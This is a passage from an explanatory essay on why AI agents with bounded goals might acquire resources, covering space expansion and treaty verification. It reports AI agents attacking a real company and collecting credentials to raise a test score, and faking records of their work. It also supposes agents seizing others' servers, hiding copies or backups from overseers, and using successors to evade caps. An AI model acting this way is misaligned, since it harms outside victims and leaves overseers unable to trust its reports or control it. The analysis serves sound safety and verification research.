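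The agents mostly treated one another as allies. They shared their discoveries freely, and METR saw no sign that they tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing, although their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. One agent's success did not hurt the others, so they had little reason to compete. A researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The same agents might have behaved very differently if only the best 10% could pass.

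A company that discovers intruding agents collecting its credentials can't easily tell whether they want a test score or permanent control. After studying the records, a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. But a potential victim has to respond before it can do this kind of analysis.

The lack of a defensive motive is not very reassuring. The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot.

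### Role-play, tests and stated reasons

The crisis games asked models to play national leaders, and a model may act as a leader in a crisis story would. Rivera and colleagues told the agents that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but they named the countries after colors, which could suggest that the scenario was invented. A model that detected this might act more recklessly because nobody could get hurt, or more carefully because researchers were watching. The results could therefore overstate or understate how aggressive a model would be in a real conflict.

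The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked a real company, so the role-play problem doesn't apply. However, they knew they were taking a test, and much of what they did was an attempt to influence the score. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how the same models would behave if they were maintaining an archive and nobody was grading them.

A model's explanation of an action may also leave out the real cause. Both Payne's study and the one by Rivera and colleagues asked for reasoning as part of each turn, so the models may have written whatever reasoning seemed to fit the role. METR had the agents' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. The agents tried hard to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained small faked results. They made little effort to falsify their reasoning, so that reasoning is somewhat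 more believable.

The investigators still had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They also couldn't rerun the main research model, so they couldn't test whether removing a supposed motive changed the behavior. The 97 out of 100 figure is probably good evidence that the scorer mattered to the agents, but not a precise measure of how many joined because of it.

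### An experiment with and without a neighbor

None of these experiments gives agents a bounded goal and varies only whether a rival is present. A working version of the weather archive could be used for such an experiment. An agent would receive 100 units of computing power, complete an archive that needs 20, and keep it intact for a fixed period. It could spend the other 80 units on backups, monitoring or general computing power, or return them without penalty.

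In half of the runs, the agent would have the network to itself. In the other half, a second agent would be looking after another town's archive on the same network. The instructions would otherwise be identical and would avoid words such as "rival" and "attack". The three kinds of agent should then behave differently:

| | Archive unfinished | Archive finished, no neighbor | Archive finished, neighbor present |
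|---|---|---|---|
| **Task-driven agent** | Gathers what it needs | Stops | Stops |
| **Defensive agent** | Gathers what it needs | Adds some protection, then stops | Adds more protection |
| **Greedy agent** | Gathers as much as it can | Keeps gathering | Keeps gathering, perhaps from the neighbor |

An agent might respond to a neighbor just as it would to any other added risk. To check this, some runs should replace the neighbor with disk failures that are equally likely to destroy the archive and equally easy to guard against. If the agent builds more defenses against the neighbor than against the disk failures, the rival's presence affects its behavior beyond the added risk.

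The researchers could also control how much the neighbor buys. If the neighbor added 10 units in some runs and 40 in others, the difference in the agent's own purchases would measure how strongly it reacts. Rivera and colleagues' rising totals could not measure this. Such a test would need more runs than most existing experiments used. If 20% of agents overbuilt when alone and 40% did so with a neighbor, researchers would need about 80 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

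The same set-up could test the agent's stated reasons. Suppose it writes that it is buying 30 more units because of the neighbor. The researchers could rerun the test from just before the purchase with every trace of the neighbor removed. If the agent usually buys the 30 units anyway, the neighbor was not the reason.

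## Expansion into space against possible aliens

An archive agent that trusted every human and AI on Earth could still fear aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares give this as one reason for an AI to keep building defenses, since distant aliens might show up millions of years from now. Aliens would also be a specific enemy for Bostrom's guardian of a single planet, which had no particular enemy to prepare for.

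Telescopes cannot prove that there are no aliens. If some exist and are spreading, they could arrive with the resources of many stars. Under the ratio formula with *m* = 1, an agent that holds one star and faces aliens with a thousand has about a 0.1% chance of winning. By the time it sees them coming, they may already control the matter it would need to catch up. The agent therefore has a reason to start gathering stars early, even though its archive fits on one server.

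*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how this reasoning could lead civilizations that want nothing from space to expand into it. Each would be happy to leave the universe empty but fears that another will take galaxies and use them against it. Each also knows that the others share this fear and would see its sensible precautions as an attack. This creates a security dilemma even though the civilizations have never met and the others may not exist. The paper concludes that "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first."

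Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization could fill the galaxies with "police probes", which would do nothing except stop anyone else from building. The galaxies could then stay almost untouched.

### What expansion would cost

Armstrong and Sandberg estimated the resources needed to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Machines would build it by taking Mercury apart, using power from the first collectors to dig out material for the next ones. Starting with one square kilometer of solar panels, they would finish in about 31 years.

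The part of each probe that copies itself might weigh 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg based this figure partly on acorns, which weigh about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. Fixed launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, so each would need to carry only enough fuel to brake.

| Rocket used for braking | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Swarm's full output needed | The same with 500-ton replicators |
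|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The 500-ton figure comes from a cautious 1980 design. Even 500 tons is a small amount of material for an agent that plans to guard something for a billion years.

Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies. A fast probe can't survive hitting even a tiny grain, so their plan calls for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. If there were ten times as many large grains, they think it would be hard to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbors. The agent could still settle the Milky Way, since trips between its stars don't require such high speeds.

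### When aliens might arrive

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and his coauthors tried to estimate how common expanding civilizations are. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

Their model has three unknowns: how often such civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and how many "hard steps" life must pass through before one can arise. A hard step is a development, perhaps the first cell, that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing them all within time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for *n*, so doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely.

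This makes it puzzling that humans are here so early. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and leave nowhere for latecomers to evolve, so a civilization like ours could only have appeared early.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we don't see any. If they were slow, we would probably see the huge regions they had changed. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion does, so anyone close enough to see them would probably have been overrun already. Hanson and colleagues also estimate that these civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000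 and 30 million galaxies.

If our descendants also expanded, they would meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In a scenario with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is only about 1%. An archive agent whose job ended after a million years would therefore have almost no reason to prepare for a meeting.

Expansion also means that an agent would meet aliens sooner. Two frontiers that approach each other at equal speed meet halfway, so aliens would take roughly twice as long to reach an agent that stayed at home. For example, a meeting that would happen in 490 million years if both expanded would happen in about a billion if only the aliens did. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep a peaceful border.

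### Doubts about the estimates

The astronomer David Kipping offers a simpler explanation in *Solar Hegemony* (2025). Humans may live early in the universe's history because the small red stars that make up three-quarters of all stars never produce observers. If so, it is not very surprising that humans live early or that they orbit a different kind of star. A universe-wide deadline, such as the one set by grabby aliens, explains only why humans are early. In Kipping's analysis, the small-star explanation fits the two facts about 70 times better than a simple deadline does.

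Both explanations could be true, but then our early arrival would be weaker evidence for grabby aliens. In Hanson and colleagues' calculations, if planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years and there are six hard steps, humans are among the earliest 10.6% or less. That is a bit lucky, but it can be explained without aliens. Hanson and colleagues object that ruling out small stars assumes advanced life must follow a path like Earth's, when it might also arise on ocean worlds, for instance.

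There may also be no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that complex life had to wait for the Earth's surface to become suitable and then evolved without extraordinary luck. They don't claim to have disproved hard steps. If they are right, the timing part of the grabby model loses its support, but this would not reassure the archive agent, because intelligent life might be more common than the hard-steps model implies.

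The empty sky is also weak evidence if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of a visible frontier counts against loud civilizations but doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expansion caused only subtle changes, they could no longer estimate its speed from the sky. The agent would then know very little about when aliens might arrive or how fast they would be moving, and their speed strongly affects how much warning it would get.

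### How much warning an outpost gives

Suppose the agent keeps an outpost *R* light-years from home, and a hostile fleet passes it at a fraction *v* of the speed of light. The outpost's message takes *R* years to reach home, and the fleet takes *R*/*v* years. The agent therefore gets

*R*/*v* − *R* = *R*(1/*v* − 1)

years of notice. To get *N* years of notice, it needs outposts at a distance of *Nv*/(1 − *v*) light-years. It also needs them in every direction, since the fleet could come from anywhere. The last column below assumes one outpost for every 10,000 square light-years of a sphere around home.

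| Speed of the fleet | Distance needed for 1,000 years of notice | Outposts on the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 light-years | 16 |
| 50% | 1,000 light-years | 1,260 |
| 90% | 9,000 light-years | 102,000 |
| 99% | 99,000 light-years | 12 million |
| 99.9% | 999,000 light-years | 1.3 billion |

Outposts that give 1,000 years of notice against a fleet at half light speed give only ten years against one at 99% of light speed. To get 1,000 years of notice against the faster fleet, an agent would need outposts beyond the edge of the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across. The required distance keeps growing as the fleet's speed approaches that of light, so an agent that prepares for ever faster enemies will always want a larger buffer.

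A buffer doesn't help against a threat that spreads at the speed of light. Hanson and colleagues mention one example, a civilization that triggers the decay of empty space into a different state, which would destroy everything as it spread. An agent has no reason to build outposts against this because the warning would arrive together with the destruction.

The agent can also reduce how much warning it needs. If it could turn a planet into defenses in 31 years, as Armstrong and Sandberg's machines do with Mercury, outposts only 31 light-years away would give it enough warning of a fleet traveling at half the speed of light. For a fleet at 99% of light speed, the outposts would need to be about 3,100 light-years away. If the agent kept its defenses ready at home, it might need no outposts at all. The stockpile might alarm its neighbors on Earth, but it would use far less of the galaxy.

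Outposts don't make the warning arrive any sooner, either, because light from the fleet continues past the outpost and reaches home at the same time as the outpost's message would. A large enough telescope at home could give the same warning, so an outpost helps only by detecting things too faint to see from home.

However, a line of outposts 100 light-years apart would almost certainly miss a probe like the ones Armstrong and Sandberg imagine, which coast with a cross-section of one square centimeter. An agent that feared such probes might want a guard at every star where they could land. If stars are spread evenly, the number of guards grows with the cube of the buffer's radius, so doubling the radius requires eight times as many.

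### Colonies that become rivals

A guard at a distant star needs enough power to stop an invader, and it could use that power to invade others. Many colonies would be too far away for the agent to supervise. If it sent a question to a colony 100,000 light-years away, it would wait 200,000 years for the answer.

Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that human expansion into space would probably make catastrophe more likely. The technology for steering asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also steer them toward it. Phil Torres argued in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018) that settlers would split into very different species and cultures, too far apart for any government to keep the peace or for deterrence to work reliably. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in 2019 that this picture of endless war was unpersuasive, and that taking it too seriously could delay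 or prevent a flourishing human future in space.

Deudney and Torres wrote mainly about people, whose descendants change whether or not anyone wants them to. An AI could send out exact copies of itself, so its colonies would at least start with the same goal. Hanson had argued that colonies would still change through selection, because the fastest and most wasteful expanders would reach new territory first. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that he assumes expansion happens in many short hops. If probes fly directly to their destinations, the furthest colony might be at most two steps removed from the original civilization.

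The number of hops could matter a lot. Suppose each hop founds a new generation of colonies, which has a 0.1% chance of changing its goal. The chance that the goal has changed at least once is 63% after 1,000 short hops, but only 0.2% after two long ones.

The risk also grows with the number of colonies. If the agent sent guards to 116 million galaxies and each guard independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of turning against home, the chance that at least one did would be about 11%. With 4.1 billion galaxies, it would be about 98%. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, since the expansion of the universe would prevent the most distant colonies from ever returning. On the other hand, each galaxy would contain many guards, and a flaw in the original design would affect all of them.

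A guard could become dangerous even if its goal never changed. After a million years without reliable news, it might conclude that the agent at home had become corrupted and that protecting the archive meant replacing that agent. To prevent this, the home agent could send colonies that only watch and report, or dormant copies of the archive. These would be much less able to threaten home, but they couldn't stop an invasion.

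A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested that we might want to settle some rules for all our descendants before they leave, because people will one day be too dispersed to coordinate. For an AI, this would mean writing the limits into every probe. If they later turned out to be wrong, correcting them across the galaxy could take 100,000 years.

### Hiding and the dark forest

Turchin and Denkenberger point out that aliens would see the machinery of a space-filling AI as weapons, whatever the AI's goals were. If the aliens were peaceful but nervous, a precautionary expansion could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

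Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) presents an extreme form of this danger. In the novel, civilizations are like armed hunters in a dark forest, who stay silent and shoot anyone who reveals their own position. They all want to survive, matter is limited, and none can be sure of a stranger's intentions. A weak civilization might overtake a strong one before the strong one finds out. The scenario combines Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack with the motive for preventive war, at distances that make communication almost useless.

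Armstrong and Sandberg's results count against this idea. They consider a "deadly probes" scenario, in which machines destroy young civilizations, and note that putting such machines everywhere would take few resources. Very few civilizations would then escape notice, so the fact that humans still exist, in no particularly unusual place, makes the scenario less likely. Earth's atmosphere has also contained oxygen for more than two billion years, which a distant astronomer could take as a sign of life. Anyone who wanted to eliminate possible rivals early has had plenty of time to find Earth.

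An attacker has to destroy its victim with the first strike. If colonies or hidden backups survive, the attack turns a possible enemy into a certain one and may reveal the attacker's location. A few dormant backups around nearby stars could therefore make an archive agent safer without making it look much more threatening.

Staying quiet protects the agent from aliens that search for rivals, but not from aliens that use every planet they reach, who would find the archive whether or not it had ever sent a signal. These settlers would lose almost nothing by leaving its star alone, since a civilization with 100,000 average galaxies would have about 10 trillion stars by Hanson and colleagues' count. The agent's best defense against them might therefore be to tell them clearly how little it wants instead of hiding.

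The agent could also expand in secret. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilization would need only slightly more effort to take over the universe discreetly than openly, since probes are tiny and a single Dyson swarm in another galaxy would be hard to notice. However, aliens that discovered a secret expansion would have even more reason to suspect the agent of hostile intent.

A treaty wouldn't easily solve this. If the agent and some aliens 1,000 light-years away agreed not to build fleets, each side's view of the other would always be 1,000 years out of date. A fleet that left at 99% of light speed would arrive ten years after the first sign of its departure. Each side could station inspectors in the other's territory, but their alarms would also take 1,000 years to arrive. The inspectors would therefore have to be powerful enough to stop a violation themselves, which would make them look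 much like an occupying army.

### Attack and defense between stars

The balance between attack and defense depends on whether the attacker wants to destroy a target or take it, and destroying it is easier. At 99% of light speed, a one-kilogram object carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. An outpost ten light-years away that saw the object pass could give home about 37 days' warning. Observers also couldn't easily tell a settlement probe from a missile, because the main difference is whether it slows down at the end.

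A settler has to arrive intact, brake, and build an industry from rock, while the defender already has the power of a star. Dust makes it harder to arrive intact. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would destroy an unshielded probe at 99% of light speed. As a rough example, suppose the defender surrounded its home with a shell of such grains as wide as the Earth's orbit. About 14 trillion tons of dust, less than a ten-millionth of Mercury's mass, would stop 29 of every 30 probes of the smallest size. With twice as much dust, only one in 900 would get through, so the attacker would have to send 30 times as many probes to get the same number past the shield.

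The agent would have to keep replacing dust that drifted away, and an attacker could shield its probes. Dust would also do much less against a missile, since a large missile might survive the grains and the wreckage of a small one could still hit the target. Hundreds of scattered copies would protect a weather archive from missiles, but this defense wouldn't work for a statue.

Distance also hides the agent's defensive preparations. If aliens 1,000 light-years away launched a fleet at 90% of light speed, the information they had at launch would be about 2,100 years old when the fleet arrived. A cautious attacker would have to plan for everything the agent could have built in that time.

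These advantages support fortifying one solar system more than taking over galaxies. The main reason to take distant galaxies is to keep aliens from using their matter, which works only if aliens haven't already taken it. If Hanson and colleagues are right that others hold nearly half the universe, the agent is too late to prevent rivals from arising and can only decide where its border with them will be.

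### When expansion is almost free

The agent may have reason to expand into space even if it is unlikely to meet aliens. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that aliens will ever destroy the archive, and that filling 116 million galaxies with guards would halve that chance. This would reduce the risk by only one in two million, but the agent might give up nothing it cares about by using half an hour of the Sun's energy to do it. As in the satiation example, an enormous stock of defenses can be justified if the agent gives up little enough to build it.

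The low odds of an alien threat make the agent's own colonies look more dangerous by comparison. To be worth sending, all the guards together must add less than a one-in-two-million risk to the archive. If they failed independently, each would need less than about a 4-in-a-quadrillion chance of destroying it. If each guard's chance were one in a billion, the guards together would be about 110,000 times as dangerous as the aliens they were meant to stop. With only a thousand listening posts, each could pose about 100,000 times the risk allowed for a guard and still meet the same overall limit, although the posts would offer less protection. If the agent instead thought aliens were almost certain to overrun its home eventually, much riskier guards could be worth sending.

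Even an agent worried about aliens would have little reason to hurry. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, waiting 1,000 years before launching at 99% of light speed would put only about one in four million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The agent could spend those years testing its probes and letting humans inspect them. If it rushed to launch, the reason would more likely be fear that someone on Earth was about to stop it than fear of aliens.

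## The INF Treaty and limits on AI stockpiles

Two archive agents that keep buying servers to match each other would both gain by stopping at, say, 100 each. Unlike civilizations a thousand light-years apart, they are close enough to check on each other, but each needs a way to verify that the other has only the 100 servers it claims. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear missiles. They solved it for one class of missile, at least for a time, with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

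The missiles were part of an arms spiral. As the U.S. Department of Defense recounts, the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles in the mid-1970s with the SS-20, which was accurate, easy to move and hide, and able to hit targets in Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe while seeking talks to reduce both sides' forces.

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It didn't cover missiles on ships or aircraft. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A complete ban like this is easier to check than a numerical limit, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation and nobody has to keep count.

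Each side could also send inspectors to the other's bases and factories, which no earlier arms treaty between them had allowed. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report from the American agency that ran the visits, lists five kinds:

| Inspection | What the inspectors did |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked each side's initial list of missiles and sites |
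| Elimination | Watched the other side destroy its missiles |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site had stopped its missile work |
| Short-notice | Visited declared or formerly declared sites, 20 times a year at first, then 15, then 10 |
| Factory gate | Lived outside one plant in each country, in teams of up to 30, and checked vehicles as they left |

Inspectors had to be stationed permanently at the factory gates because some banned and permitted missiles looked alike. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the United States could monitor any Soviet plant that made a permitted missile with a stage outwardly similar to a banned one. The Americans did this at Votkinsk, where the Soviets had assembled SS-20s.

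The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Continuing the inspections might not have caught this, since they covered only sites the two sides had declared.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) describes how Russia allegedly hid the missile's purpose. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American officials said that Russia ran such tests, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher, and that the two sets of tests together gave it a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia replied that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometers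 when tested at its maximum range. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister, but observers could not determine the missile's range from the canister.

The United States withdrew on August 2, 2019. According to PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*, another reason for leaving was that China had never joined the treaty and was building up the same kind of missile. Two archive agents with a cap on their servers would have a similar problem if a third agent nearby kept buying servers.

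### When inspection helps an attacker

Rivals rarely sign treaties like this, although an agreement to stop arming could save both of them a lot of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker. They point out that the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole answer, because a state could let foreign inspectors go wherever they liked.

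In their model, one side might arm in secret while the other watches. Suppose an archive agent that has signed a cap considers a secret build-up. In any month the build-up costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success would leave the agent better off by *G* than if its neighbor had caught it. If the build-up hasn't succeeded yet, the neighbor detects it with probability *τ*. The agreement is worth *S* to the agent, which loses this benefit if it gets caught or once its new strength becomes obvious. Leaving out discounting, the agent has no reason to cheat if

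[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

An agent's neighbor has to watch more closely if the agent can arm faster. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. If the build-up has a 10% chance of succeeding each month, the neighbor needs an 11% chance of detecting it. If everything else stays the same, a 20% chance of success raises the required detection rate to 38%, and a 30% chance raises it to 71%.

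Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection carried no danger, some level of it would always be enough to sustain an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, a cheater would only start the arms race that both sides would have had anyway. But inspection does carry a danger. Past a certain level of access, the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the agreement. If catching cheaters takes more access than that, no agreement is possible.

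Iraq is their most striking example. By 1996 it had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing UN inspectors, and the sites it protected most included Saddam Hussein's palaces. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programs also ran his personal security. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. An inspection that could prove Iraq had no weapons would also have revealed how to reach Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An archive agent that refused to let its neighbor inspect a vault could give the same false impression.

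Inspection can also reveal weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. But Britain rejected the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and its promise to defend France depended on other countries not knowing this.

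The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The trade-off came up in these races, though other disputes helped keep them going.

The INF negotiators got around the trade-off by inspecting less. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed monitoring a single plant with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the other missiles worked. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide its incompetence. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty after domestic political changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

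The danger to an archive agent depends on what an inspector would find besides the servers. If the inspector had to read the agent's software, it would learn about flaws in the code. In the earlier example with 100 flaws, if an inspection raised the neighbor's chance of finding each flaw from 50% to 90%, the number open to attack would rise from 25 to 45.

The agent could reduce this danger by keeping its secrets away from the equipment under inspection. The weather records can be stored on ordinary disks, which don't need AI chips, so the agent could let inspectors count its chips without telling them where its backups are. This works less well for sensors and defensive software, which have to run on the machines the inspectors want to see.

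A bounded goal also makes a simpler agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have removed the need to tell trucks from military vehicles, but it would have badly damaged their economies. An agent with a finished archive has no economy to damage, so it could give up nearly all of its general computing power and lose only protection, provided its neighbor did the same.

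### Counting chips

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), place AI in a "dead zone" where they doubt arms control can work, because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and both sectors depend on it heavily. Inspectors who examined an AI model's algorithms and training data might learn military and commercial secrets, whereas inspectors of nuclear power plants learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware.

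Their objection is strongest when inspectors have to find out what an AI is doing. A cap on the amount of computing power is easier to verify, since inspectors can count chips without reading any software. Most recent proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the hardware for roughly this reason. States and companies are the parties in these proposals, so the proposals don't cover an AI that signs for itself.

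*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and divides verification into three jobs: watching the chips inspectors know about, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

Watching known chips is probably the easiest part of verification. Inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic from outside the chips, and rerun a sample of the work that the owner has declared. If they still aren't satisfied, they can cut the power to the whole building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would move all AI chip clusters above a small size into declared facilities. Any cluster above that size found elsewhere would be a violation, much as a single banned missile was under the INF Treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)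 advises against putting these facilities on sensitive military sites. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because inspectors there could see too much besides the chips.

Inspectors can track new chips because so few companies make them. Only ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC manufactures almost all of the advanced processors. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks such choke points, and cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American export controls. Both claims can be true, because chip production is concentrated in a few companies while knowledge of how to get more out of each chip spreads easily.

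Finding hidden chips is the hardest job. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually spot a site with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records help less, because a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine can use power just as steadily.

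The 10,000 figure comes from that one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But an owner who tried to hide a site might conceal one ten times as large. The draft treaty would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

### Copies that never signed

Since an AI can easily hide dormant copies of itself, a cap on copies would be nearly impossible to verify. A cap on chips would at least limit how many copies could run at once.

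A treaty limiting AI stockpiles would also have to specify whom it binds. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States had to work out new arrangements with the successor states, six of which had sites subject to inspection under the INF Treaty. An AI could make a thousand copies of itself in an afternoon, or build a successor with a different name and claim that the successor never agreed to the treaty. The cap should therefore apply to the combined stockpile of an agent and all its copies and successors, whatever their names.

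A hidden stock matters more when the cap is low. Suppose each agent may have 100 servers and one hides 10 more. Under the ratio formula with *m* = 1, the cheater's chance of winning a contest rises from 50% to 52%. With a cap of 10 servers, the same hidden stock raises it to 67%. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few secret bombs change less. So two frightened agents that set a very low cap could make each other more nervous unless they also improved the inspections.

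### Breaking out in days

Breakout means exceeding a limit so quickly that the other side can't respond in time. Battleships took years to build, which is partly why the interwar naval treaties could do without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because the factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers.

AI agents could break out faster still. Suppose an agent needs three days to rent or seize enough computing power to overwhelm its neighbor. If inspectors came at random 20 times a year, as often as the INF Treaty first allowed, the chance of a visit during those three days would be only about 15%, even if they always chose the right site. Because visits alone are not enough, AI agents would need continuous monitoring, as at the factory gates, and a response prepared before a breakout was detected.

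An agent could also use chips it doesn't own. If it has found flaws in software that other people run, it may be able to take over their servers when it needs them. An inspector could correctly count the agent's own 100 servers and miss 10,000 others it could seize. Fixing software flaws would help enforce the cap by leaving the agent fewer machines to take over.

### Better software erodes a cap

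Even an honest count of chips becomes less informative as software improves. If the amount of work each chip can do grows by a factor of *g* every year, a hidden tenth of the cap can do what the whole cap could do at signing after

ln 10 / ln *g* years.

This takes about 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year and about 1.3 years if it grows sixfold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such improvements to lower the computing power needed for dangerous abilities, but they don't say how quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which means efficiency slightly less than tripled each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly growth of 1.8 to 5.3 times, so the sixfold rate is a little faster than their fastest case. However, their data ended in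 2023, and AIs that improve their own software might progress faster.

The table shows how many H100s a task needs as software improves, starting from 100,000 at signing. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of each size.

| Chips needed for the same task | Years at threefold growth | Years at sixfold growth | How easily inspectors could find the site |
|---|---|---|---|
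| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | Difficult to hide, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 | Satellites can usually spot the cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.6 | The cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.9 | Everything fits in a 12-meter container |

The parties could keep lowering the cap to make up for this. If efficiency tripled every year, they would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually, and a cap of 100,000 chips would fall to about 410 after five years. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, it would fall to about 13. A company that sells AI services would never agree to this, but an archive agent might, because storing old weather records takes few chips. As the cap fell, the hidden stocks would become larger relative to it, so the inspections would have to improve.

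Erosion is less serious between two agents that use the same improvements. If both get three times as much computation from every chip, a hidden stock one-tenth the size of the other side's declared stock still provides only a tenth as much computation. Erosion matters more if one agent keeps a discovery to itself, or if the other party can't improve as quickly, as is the case for humans. A stock of chips that was too small to threaten humans when they signed might be large enough two years later, even if every agent had kept to the cap.

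### Who would inspect and punish

Rivals can avoid the trade-off between transparency and security by using a neutral inspector, who sees everything and reports only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that the parties may not trust such an inspector to be impartial or to keep their secrets. Iraq had good reason to worry about this. Each of two archive agents would have to consider whether the inspector was secretly working for the other agent, or whether the other agent had broken into the inspector's computers.

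Humans have some advantages as inspectors. They run the chip factories and power plants, so they already have much of the information they need, and they may not care which of two weather archives is safer. But they aren't neutral about AI. An agent that has hidden a backup from its town council won't want to show it to a human inspector, who might tell the council. Humans would also be too slow to stop a breakout that took hours, unless they had authorized automatic systems to cut the power.

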